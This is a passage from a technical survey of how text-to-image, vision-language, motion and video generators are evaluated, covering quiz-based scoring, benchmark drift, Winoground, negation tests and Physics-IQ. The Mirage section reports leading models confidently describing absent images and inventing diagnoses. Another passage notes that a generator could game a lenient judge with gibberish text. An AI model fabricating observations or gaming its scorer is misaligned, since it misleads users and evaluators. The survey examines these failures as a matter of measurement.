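Kamath and colleagues measured both marks on real systems. Their prompts contain between three and ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts and relations), as in "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Human annotators judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the atoms right but only 31.0% of the prompts entirely right. If each atom had an independent 84.4% chance of being right, about 36% of such prompts would be entirely right, so most of the gap between the two marks comes from requiring every atom in a prompt to be right.

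Scoring a picture by quiz depends on how accurately a model answers the questions. The best answering model that Cho and colleagues tried agreed with people on 73.8% of questions. It counted wrongly in about 40% of cases, and when asked whether a sign had the right words on it, it almost always said yes if the sign had any words at all. It scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 80.5%, while people scored it at 59.1%, but it ranked the three generators in the study much as people did. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that the answering model was at fault for under a quarter of the wrong answers in their own quiz, and that the rest came from the pictures.

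The questions themselves can be poor. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that the Davidsonian method generated the question "is there another person?" A picture passes this question regardless of which person is angry.

### The probability of a yes

Lin and colleagues proposed putting the whole prompt into one question and reading off how likely a vision-language model is to answer yes:

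VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

The probability matters because some judges answer yes too readily. LLaVA-1.5, one of the judges Lin and colleagues tested, answered yes to 80% of the Winoground questions whose right answer was no. Two yes answers can still have different probabilities. With a judge that Lin and colleagues trained themselves, VQAScore passed 46.0% of Winoground items.

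Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, uses one question per atom but averages the probabilities of the right answers instead of counting how many answers are right. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on six of the raven questions and 0.05 on the one about the raven's mouth. The ordinary average is 0.82. The geometric mean, which multiplies the seven numbers and takes the seventh root, is lower at 0.62, but still far from the 0 of an all-or-nothing mark. The geometric version gave Gemini 44.6, while people's all-or-nothing mark was 31.0.

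Earlier comparisons of these methods changed the judge model along with the method, so it was unclear which one caused a difference in scores. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) ran several of the methods with the same recent judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The CLIPScore figures come from earlier publications and use CLIP instead. The first two columns give the rank correlation with human ratings on two sets of images, and the last gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test with negated captions.

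| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | Negated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.55 | 0.67 | 35% |
| Soft-TIFA (ordinary average) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 19% |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 85% |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 87% |

Neither the quiz nor the single question is better on every benchmark. On GenEval 2, whose prompts come from templates and split cleanly into parts, Kamath and colleagues found the geometric version of Soft-TIFA slightly ahead of VQAScore. On GenAI-Bench, whose prompts come from graphic designers, VQAScore is well ahead.

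The 19% is below chance, and Ramos and colleagues traced it to an assumption that the right answer is always yes. If the prompt is "a field with no horse" and the question is "is there a horse?", a faithful picture gets a no and loses the mark. Their remedy is to have the judge answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the caption alone, and to reward agreement:

a = p_v · p_t + n_v · n_t

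Here p_v and p_t are the probabilities of yes from the picture and the caption, and n_v and n_t are the probabilities of no. If n_v and n_t are both 0.95, the picture scores about 0.90, whereas the old rule would give it 0.05. DEPICT averages this quiz score with VQAScore.

Its gain over VQAScore alone is small, and changing the judge often matters more. Replacing VQAScore's 2024 judge with Qwen3-VL-4B raised its correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.55 to 0.63, though the correlation fell slightly on TIFA160. Two papers that both report "VQAScore" may therefore be using quite different judges.

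### Scores that drift

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, CLIP names their colours, and a program works out their positions from the boxes the detector draws around them. When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images. Its known weaknesses included prompts such as "a suitcase under a table", where the boxes overlap so much that the program is likely to mark a correct picture wrong.

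Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments on pictures from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's scores. Six of the eight are below, older ones first.

| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
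| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap between GenEval's scores and people's has grown to 17.7 points, enough to change how the models rank. People put Gemini first, while GenEval puts it behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel. One cause is that newer generators' pictures no longer resemble the ones GenEval's detector was trained on. Dining tables in the training pictures usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector failed to recognize one that Bagel had drawn differently.

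Two papers found that GenEval makes errors in opposite directions. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling image generators, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of its pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. That audit covered only rejected pictures, so it could not have found any that GenEval wrongly accepted. *DynEval* (2026) found that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted images that people rate low.

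Using a vision-language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three successive versions of the Qwen judge. Each version's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. Splitting the prompt into questions reduced the drop, perhaps because a strange-looking picture interferes less with "is there a cow?" than with a question about the whole scene. A separate problem is that developers can tune a generator to a fixed list of prompts. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) helps with this by continually producing new ones, but its results still depend on the judge.

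### How many tries

The bet with Alexander required three prompts out of five, with ten tries at each. If a share p of a model's pictures is right, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try at a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a correct picture, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries is about 65%. The chance of passing at least three of five such prompts is then about 77%, compared with under 1% when each prompt gets a single try.

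| Share of pictures that are right | Passes 3 of 5, one try each | Passes 3 of 5, ten tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 77% |
| 30% | 16% | over 99.9% |

Giving a model ten tries reasonably tests whether it can ever draw the scene, but it is a poor test of whether the model reliably follows the sentence, since one that is wrong nine times in ten will usually pass. Ten tries also magnify small mistakes in marking. If a rater wrongly accepts one picture in twenty, a model that is never right has the same 32% chance of passing as the model in the first row.

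The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally hard, which is seldom true. DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 pictures right. With a 22% chance on every prompt, it would have passed at least three prompts more than 99% of the time. But nine of the 11 correct pictures were cats in top hats, and it passed only two prompts. The counts for each prompt are more informative than the pass-or-fail result or the overall share. GPT-4o's five first-try successes were also much stronger evidence than the rule required, since a model with a 10% success rate would achieve that once in 100,000 attempts.

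Chance affects large benchmarks too, since a different seed gives a different picture. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimated that with one picture per prompt, a benchmark score varied by about 1.3 points for one Stable Diffusion model and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four pictures per prompt roughly halved the variation. Kamath and colleagues note that papers on new generators often report gains of two or three points.

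### Which caption removes the noise best

Another method tests the generator without having it draw anything. A diffusion model, the noise-removing kind of generator, should get more help from a caption that fits the picture than from one that doesn't. The tester takes a finished picture, adds noise, and runs the network once with each candidate caption, using the same noise and the same steps each time. The model's choice is the caption with the smallest average error:

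chosen caption = argmin over c of E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

This is the training loss from before, except that the picture now stays fixed while the caption changes. Given a picture of the raven with the key, the tester would compare the loss for the right caption with the loss for one in which the woman has the key. Researchers call a diffusion model used this way a diffusion classifier.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested how well three versions of Stable Diffusion choose captions on ten existing benchmarks. The models often beat CLIP on spatial relations but were weak at counting. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the best of the three at generating images but the worst at choosing captions, with 39% correct against 43% for the earlier versions.

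The researchers suspected that the benchmark photographs looked too unlike the pictures a model makes, which tend to be glossy, with the object in the centre. So they had each model generate pictures from GenEval's prompts, kept those that three people all accepted, and offered the original prompt alongside altered ones, such as "right of" for "left of". The models chose well on their own pictures but much worse on one another's, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did especially badly on the other models' pictures. Some noise levels were also more useful than others. Adjusting their weights with 5% of a benchmark's data recovered much of the loss on real photographs, but this requires labelled examples before the test can begin.

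The success on their own pictures deserves some caution. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced only 6 acceptable pictures out of 400 for the prompts about position, so its result there rests on very few cases, all of them scenes it had already managed to draw.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues looked for biases by comparing Stable Diffusion 2 with a version of CLIP that shares its text encoder (*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, 2026). When a picture showed two fruits in their natural colours, the diffusion classifier gave the queried fruit the other one's colour 64% of the time, against 87% for CLIP. They state that the diffusion classifier also matched attributes to objects correctly more often than CLIP in every additional category they tested, but their figures contradict this for materials and textures, where it was right 7.9% of the time and CLIP 25.9%.

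The diffusion classifier did worse than CLIP in other ways. It was much more likely to be misled when the largest object came last in the caption and the caption's mistake concerned a smaller one, and its accuracy fell much further when the researchers altered the background. The rule helps explain this, because it averages the error over the whole picture, so a large object or a busy background counts for more than a small detail. A key in a raven's mouth takes up very little of a picture, so a diffusion classifier could choose the wrong caption there even if the model had learned the difference.

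### The judge must already read pictures

A judge model has to work out whether a sentence is true of a picture. This is the reverse conversion, from image to language, and Lin and colleagues remark that it may be as difficult as generating the picture. A high VQAScore therefore can't resolve doubts about whether any machine can connect words with pictures, because the score is reliable only if the judge can do so.

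The circularity matters less when the only question is which of two generators follows sentences better. A judge can be useful for that if people have recently checked it on similar pictures, but the checks are hard to keep up to date. Kamath and colleagues note that test prompts must be difficult for the generator and easy for the judge, and that fewer prompts meet both conditions as generators improve. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) add in *FineGRAIN* that tests of vision-language models have not kept pace with the complexity of the scenes.

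A judge may also miss the same distinctions as the generator. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP to encode the prompt, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to score the image. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", the generator may draw the wrong scene and the score will hardly fall.

Diffusion classifiers need no outside judge because the tester knows each picture's correct caption in advance, but they test how well the model matches pictures to captions, not whether it can draw one. Human raters also avoid the circularity of using one model to judge another, and every automatic score in this section is validated against their ratings.

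Hu and colleagues suggested using TIFA to train generators as well as to mark them. A generator trained that way would learn to draw whatever the judge accepts. If the judge were the one that accepted almost any sign with words on it, the generator could get the mark for "a sign that says 'no dogs'" by drawing a sign covered in gibberish.

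## Describing images and video in words

The vision-language models that grade pictures also write captions, answer questions about photographs and transcribe the text on signs. These tasks turn pictures into words, and a system can succeed at them for different reasons than it succeeds at drawing.

### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into a list of vectors, h₁ to hₙ. A projection, in the simplest case multiplication by a learned matrix W, converts each one into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words:

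zᵢ = W · hᵢ

The language model receives these vectors along with the words of a question, and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written, so the probability of a whole answer is

P(answer | image, question) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | z₁ … zₙ, question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The list of vectors is fairly short. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL turns a square of 336 by 336 pixels into 144 vectors, according to *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026). If the encoder leaves a detail out of these vectors, the language model can only guess it.

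Training raises the probability of the correct next token, whether the model predicts it from the image or from the other words. If a caption begins "a woman is washing dishes in the", "sink" is a good prediction even without the picture. The same sort of shortcut lets an image generator ignore word order.

A caption can also leave out details that a drawing has to specify. CLOWNS had to put the clown's feet somewhere, but a caption can say "a clown at a circus" without mentioning the pedestal. The caption would be true even if the system had missed the pedestal. A tester can ask what the clown is standing on, but the question reveals that he is standing on something, and "a pedestal" is a reasonable guess.

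Some tests let a model decline to answer. On *VB* (2026), which tests judgments about what is visible in a photograph, GPT-5 declined 78 of 300 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 14. Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.727 against 0.625, but the score depends partly on how much credit the tester gives for answering "can't tell".

### Taking the picture away

The simplest control is to ask the same questions without the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them with no image attached. Leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that testers commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

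Some of the invented images showed unusual cases. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from skin photographs, heart tracings and scans that had not been supplied. It reported diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than a normal result or no diagnosis. Perhaps people seldom post questions about pictures of healthy skin, so a model gives disease a higher probability in a skin photograph that someone asks about than in skin generally.

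They then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Part of that is lucky guessing, which the ratio doesn't subtract. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three other benchmarks also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept a lower share, roughly half.

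For those three, they deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions survived. These are Gemini 3 Pro's results:

| Benchmark | No image | With image | With image, surviving questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

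A rough calculation helps to interpret the table. Suppose a model answers a share v of the questions from the image, and on the rest guesses as well as it does with no image. If a is its accuracy with the image and g its accuracy without, then

a = v + (1 − v) · g, so v = (a − g) / (1 − g)

This gives v = 66% for MMMU-Pro and 54% for MicroVQA. On the remaining questions, where guessing from the text has already failed, the score should be about v. The MMMU-Pro result of 73% is roughly in line with this, but the MicroVQA result of 23% is far lower and close to the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options. Either the wording gave away the answers to most of the questions that Gemini got right, or the remaining questions are much harder to answer from the image. The deletion also removes some good questions, since if three models chose at random among five options, at least one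 of them would be right on about half the questions.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test it beat all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, so a convincing account of what an X-ray shows isn't evidence that the system used the X-ray.

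Telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess is a weaker control than leaving out the image without comment. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when asked to guess, so a tester who uses only that control will underestimate how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers.

Even the stronger control can't show whether a model guessed a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats a match only as a proxy for guessing, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model guessed when it had the image. A model might say that a London bus is red because it guessed, because the picture shows it, or both.

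Translation researchers ran into this problem earlier. As Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026) recount in *IMGMT*, many systems that used a picture to help translate a sentence scored about the same when a tester swapped in an unrelated picture. Later work found that pictures help mainly when the text is damaged or ambiguous. A test called CoMMuTE therefore uses 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two pictures that call for different translations, so a system that ignores the picture can't get both right.

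### Pictures that contradict the usual answer

The usual answer can also be wrong for a particular picture. If a dog is shown with five legs and the system says four, it has described dogs in general instead of the dog in the picture. Lee and colleagues cite work with altered pictures in which models relied on what is usually true over what was visible.

Everyday photographs can reveal the same habit. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) reports that on What's Up, a test with photographs of two objects, a version of CLIP chose the right caption 92.2% of the time when the answer was "on" but only 22.3% of the time when it was "under". This suggests that CLIP mostly picks "on". With equal numbers of each, the average would be 57%, which would hide this bias and look like a weak grasp of both words. A test that used only pictures of things on tables would have made CLIP seem to understand "on"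 very well.

### The same words in different roles

Winoground, the word-order test on which CLIPScore did so badly, removes another kind of help. In the original paper, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, use the example of a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. Four experts wrote 400 such pairs and found a photograph for each caption. With s(c, i) as a model's score for caption c and image i, the rule for passing an item is

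min[s(c₀, i₀), s(c₁, i₁)] > max[s(c₀, i₁), s(c₁, i₀)]

If the four scores were random, the two correct ones would be the highest one time in six, or about 16.7% of the time. Even the best model in 2022 did worse, passing 14.5% of items.

The formula explains how models can score below chance. If a model gives one photograph a higher score than the other whatever the caption, perhaps because it is a clearer picture, it chooses that photograph for both captions and fails. Thrush and colleagues saw signs of this on pairs from the same photo series, where most models passed nothing. A model that treats a caption as an unordered set of words also fails, since it gives both captions the same score. Models of that period came close to doing this. BLIP, another early system, preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% confidence.

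Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the usual rule is too harsh. They ask only whether the correct pairing has the higher total:

s(c₀, i₀) + s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₀, i₁) + s(c₁, i₀)

Any fixed preference for one photograph or caption now cancels out. GPT-4.1 rises from 69.75% to 91.38%, and SigLIP, a newer model of the CLIP type, rises from 10.25% to 67%. But the score expected from guessing also rises, from one in six to one in two, so SigLIP's 67% is much less impressive than it looks. Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 surpasses the human score of 85.5%, but the comparison is unfair because the human score comes from the stricter rule.

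Under the strict rule, an open model small enough to run on one good graphics card now does far better than anything from 2022. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking passed 62.8% of items. Adding a step that first identified who does what to whom in the caption raised this to 66.0%. To test which parts of the captions the model relied on, Bhattacharya also altered them. Swapping subject and object lowered the score from 62.8% to 43.0%, which suggests the model relied on those roles, but only partly. Even a perfect reader wouldn't fall to zero, because some Winoground captions differ in other ways. With subjects and objects both hidden, the model still passed 22.3%, slightly above chance.

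Winoground also has weaknesses. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of its items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual or nearly ungrammatical text. Experts also searched for each photograph in a pair separately, so the two can differ in setting, lighting and almost everything else. Delisle and Perona built a stricter successor with 1,776 pairs. They generated 80 scenes and edited one thing at a time, such as turning a red tin blue. The edits changed 8% of the pixels on average, compared with 97% for earlier tests.

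None of the 22 CLIP-type models tested beat chance on the test, and the best passed 13.9% of items. The models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of items when an edit changed the colour of one object, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% when an edit swapped the colours of two objects. They could often detect that something blue was present but not which object was blue, which is a failure of binding.

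When the photographs are almost identical, a fixed preference for one of the two captions would also produce very low scores. The scores therefore don't establish Delisle and Perona's inference that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment.

The researchers also tested three models that answer in words, on 200 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. These models chose between two options, and the order of the options introduced a new bias. When matching a caption to an image, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. The researchers therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged the results.

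Early vision-language models also made mistakes on very simple geometry, such as whether two circles overlap. Models still had trouble with exact position in 2026. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) asks a model to point to the right place on a screenshot, and the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 31% to 32% of the time. People scored 96.9%, but on the easier task of choosing between two candidates. Pointing requires the model to turn what it sees into coordinates, so some of the errors may come from that step.

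### Questions with "not" in them

Negation is difficult for models that interpret images as well as for those that generate them. NegBench, an early test, includes image searches such as "A photo of a dog not on grass" (*SpaceVLM*, 2025). *Bi-MCQ* (2026) reports that the best models of the time scored near chance on NegBench's negated items and strongly tended to read them as affirmative.

NegVQA instead uses questions with two possible answers. If a question asks which thing is in front of a door, adding "not" switches the correct answer to the other option. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) reports that the NegVQA study found large performance drops across 20 models.

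This design distinguishes ignoring "not" from failing to see, because a model that reads the picture well but ignores the word will score far below 50%. For example, a model that gets 90% of the ordinary questions right would score 10% on the negated ones if it always ignored "not", and 70% if it took the word into account three times out of four.

Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, measured actual scores in that region. They also tried adding a one-sentence strategy that the model wrote itself. Their program reduced each question to its form, such as "Which X is not Y?", then gave the model a few examples of that form and had it write the strategy to use from then on.

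| Model | Question alone | With the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% |

The pictures and the models' weights stayed the same, so InternVL3-8B's 14-point gain must come from better handling of the question, and at least some of its errors came from misreading the English. Advice can also lower a score. Telling the model to answer the positive question and then choose the other option is logically sound, but this fixed rule cut Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%, perhaps because the model often carried out only the first half.

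### Video and the order of events

A film can show whether Wittgenstein's old man is climbing or sliding, but a system can describe a film correctly without using the order of its frames. For example, it can tell from any one frame that a film takes place in a kitchen. To test whether a system uses the order, the tester can shuffle or reverse the frames and ask the same question again. If it does, shuffling should reduce a choice between "climbing" and "sliding" to guesswork but leave the answer about the kitchen unchanged, and reversing the frames should change "up" to "down".

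Suppose a model got 80% of such choices right with the frames in order and 78% with them shuffled. Almost all its success would have come from cues other than motion, perhaps from which way people usually face on a hill. A similar check would work for Simmons's sentence about the clown who sailed away and returned by bus.

Testing models without any frames is a useful step before testing them with shuffled ones. Asadi and colleagues did this with two video benchmarks, Video-MME, which has 2,700 multiple-choice questions, and Video-MMMU, which has 900. On each, models kept at least 60% of their accuracy without the video. If a question's wording gives away the answer, a stable score after shuffling is weak evidence about how well a model understands motion. A video test therefore needs questions that models fail without frames, and that people find easy when the frames are in order and impossible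 when they are shuffled.

### Reading a passage and using it

Lee and colleagues compared how 13 models responded to the same passage as text and as a picture of the text in black on white. They first asked each model a question five times with no passage, and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. Then they supplied a passage that supported a different answer and counted how often the model adopted that answer in all three attempts.

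They also had three of the smaller models copy the words in the pictures and scored the copies from 0 to 100 for overlap with the original text. The table covers one of their two data sets. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the differences they published.

| Model | Copying score | Adopted the answer, passage as text | Adopted the answer, passage as picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 99.2 | 57% | 28% |
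| InternVL3-8B | 98.9 | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.6 | 68% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 34% | 55% |

LLaVA transcribed the text in the pictures almost perfectly, but it was half as likely to adopt a passage's answer from a picture as from plain text. Reading a picture and using its content are therefore separate steps. Claude was much more likely to adopt the answer from a picture, though the researchers didn't test how well it transcribed the text. Adopting the answer isn't always right, since some passages were false, but a reader who fully understood the words should treat them the same way in either form.

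When a model received two passages that disagreed, one as text and one as a picture, its preference often depended more on their order than on their form. On one data set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever came last. The way a program cuts up the picture also affected the preference. When Lee and colleagues prepared Qwen's images the way LLaVA's are prepared, without changing the model itself, Qwen went from slightly favouring pictures to strongly favouring text, with a score close to LLaVA's.

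### What a correct description licenses

A correct caption of a familiar scene is weak evidence that a model used the picture, because the model may have guessed from what such scenes usually contain. The evidence is much stronger if the tester changes one detail of the picture and the answer changes correctly, provided the wording of the question doesn't reveal which version the model was shown. The tester can then conclude that the model got that detail from the picture. This result doesn't establish whether the model picked up details the caption left out, and LLaVA's results show that a model may not rely on the same detail when answering a different question.

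The cause of a wrong answer is just as hard to identify. The model may have missed a detail, misread the question or reasoned badly about details it saw correctly. Giving it the same problem in words can help distinguish these causes. *DominoBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from still images, gave two models 38 problems both as images and as text. Across four conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 got between 42% and 58% exactly right from images and between 40% and 63% from text. Text gave it no consistent advantage, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with images in three of the four conditions. But with 38 problems, a gap of five percentage points is a difference of only two answers.

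## Turning descriptions into movement

A photograph of a clown with both hands on a cart fits "the clown is pushing the cart" and "the clown is pulling the cart" equally well. A film shows whether the cart moves ahead of him or follows him. Movement therefore lets a tester check understanding of words that a still picture can't distinguish, and pairs of sentences are again a good way to do this.

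| What the film can test | A pair of sentences | What has to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "He bowed and then juggled" / "He juggled and then bowed" | Which action comes first |
| Duration | "He glanced at the crowd" / "He stared at the crowd" | How long he looks |
| Manner | "He tiptoed in" / "He stamped in" | How his feet land |
| Result | "He pushed the door" / "He pushed the door open" | Where the door ends up |
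| Cause | "The ball knocked the vase over" / "The vase fell over as the ball rolled past" | Whether the ball touches the vase before it falls |

"He almost fell" is harder than any of these. The film has to show the clown tipping so far that a fall looks certain, and then recovering. A single frame of him at his furthest tilt would suit "he fell" just as well. The film also can't show a fall that didn't happen, so viewers have to rely on their own beliefs about falling.

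### From a sentence to a moving body

The simplest version of the task produces only a moving skeleton, without scenery. The training data come from motion capture, in which cameras follow markers on a performer's body and software locates the joints. The KIT Motion-Language Dataset, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology released in 2016, pairs 3,911 recordings with 6,278 descriptions. HumanML3D, a larger collection from 2022, has 14,616 movements and 44,970 descriptions, such as "a person walks forward, turns around and sits down".

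HumanML3D stores each frame of movement as 263 numbers, which give the positions, rotations and speeds of the joints and whether the feet are touching the ground. At 20 frames a second, a five-second movement is a table of 100 rows and 263 columns. Some generators produce this table by removing noise in steps, as image generators do. Others learn a vocabulary of short snippets of movement and then predict one snippet after another, as a language model predicts words. Unlike VoxSim, neither kind has hand-written definitions of verbs.

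The usual marks depend on a separate network, similar to CLIP, that gives vectors to movements and descriptions. One mark, the Fréchet distance (FID), compares all the generated movements with all the real ones:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average vectors of the real and generated movements, Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the vectors vary around those averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A distance of 0 means the two collections have the same average and the same variation. The formula doesn't use the descriptions, so the score would not change if a generator produced a perfect sit for "jump" and a perfect jump for "sit".

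The other common measure, retrieval accuracy, does use the descriptions. For each generated movement, the test program ranks 32 descriptions, the correct one and 31 others, by how closely their vectors match the movement's. It counts how often the correct description ranks first, or in the top three. Random guessing would put it first 3% of the time and in the top three 9% of the time.

A wrong movement can still get a high mark on this test. If the description is "a person waves with the left hand" and the other 31 are about jumping, crawling and sitting down, a figure that waves its right hand would probably still match its own description best. The test would be much stricter if the list always included the same sentence with "right" in place of "left", the way Winoground pairs its captions.

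On HumanML3D, the scoring network ranked the right description in the top three for 80.7% of movements generated by MoMask, compared with 79.7% of real recordings. People wrote the descriptions while watching those recordings, so the generated movements are unlikely to fit them better. Perhaps MoMask produces the most typical movement for each description, and the scoring network matches typical movements most easily. Once a generator scores as well as real recordings, further gains are poor evidence that it follows descriptions more closely.

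A stronger test would use combinations of actions that are missing from the generator's training data. The tester could remove every training example in which somebody walks backwards while waving, keep the examples of each action alone, and then ask for both together. Randomly dividing the recordings into training and test sets doesn't achieve this, because many combinations end up in both. A generator could produce both actions but get the timing wrong, so that the figure walks backwards first and waves afterwards. This is easier to check with skeletons than with video, because the joint positions are already numbers and a short program can test whether the hand was waving while the feet moved backwards, without a judge model.

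### Video generators as simulators

A video generator has to produce the whole scene. Most work much like image generators, but they remove noise from a block of frames together. Many also take a first frame along with the prompt, so the frame determines what the scene looks like and the prompt mainly affects what happens next.

In 2024 OpenAI presented its generator Sora as a step towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, set out the dispute over such claims. Supporters argue that a system can't predict the next frame well without learning that objects fall down and that juice colours water. Sceptics answer that the system only watches and never acts, so it can't easily separate causes from things that merely go together, and that copying common patterns may be enough to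 look realistic. (Whether a generator that predicted everything correctly would contain a model of the world in any deeper sense is a separate question.)

To test the claim, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, each twice and from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one event, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those seconds, usually with a description of the scene that doesn't give away the ending, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. In the domino video, the last frame given shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching its neighbour.

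Because the camera never moves, a program can find the action by looking for pixels that change from frame to frame. It marks those pixels in the real film and in the generated one, and measures the overlap:

overlap = |M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|

M_real and M_gen are the sets of marked pixels. One version of the measure checks only where things moved, not when. A second compares the films frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much movement occurred at each place. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between the films' pixels. A film in which a ball takes the right path but starts two seconds late could score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

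On the final score, 100 represents the difference between the two real takes, which is the best anyone could expect. Motamed and colleagues also showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of films, one real and one generated, and asked it to pick the generated one. Accuracy near 50% means Gemini did little better than guessing at telling generated films from real ones.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Gemini spotted the generated film |
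|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet, given one frame | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere, given one frame | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Motamed and colleagues concluded that physical understanding was "unrelated to visual realism", but the table only weakly supports this. The correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, so the more realistic generators tended to do worse, but with only eight generators this could easily be chance (p = 0.249). The result also depends heavily on Sora. Without it, the correlation is about +0.2. Sora lost marks partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, although the prompt forbade it, and a cut changes pixels all over the frame.

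Sora's films were the hardest to tell from real ones and had the worst score, so even without a correlation, we can conclude that a realistic film can be wrong. For a scene in which someone lowered a burning match into water, Runway generated a photorealistic film in which a candle appeared and caught light. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as its film began, presumably because most pool tables are green. The same kind of prior made image generators put the astronaut on the horse.

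People mostly agreed with the scores. When shown a real film and a generated one with the same starting point, they judged the generated film more physically plausible in only 3 of 200 comparisons. When they compared two generators, they chose the higher-scoring one in three out of four matches.

### The audit of Physics-IQ

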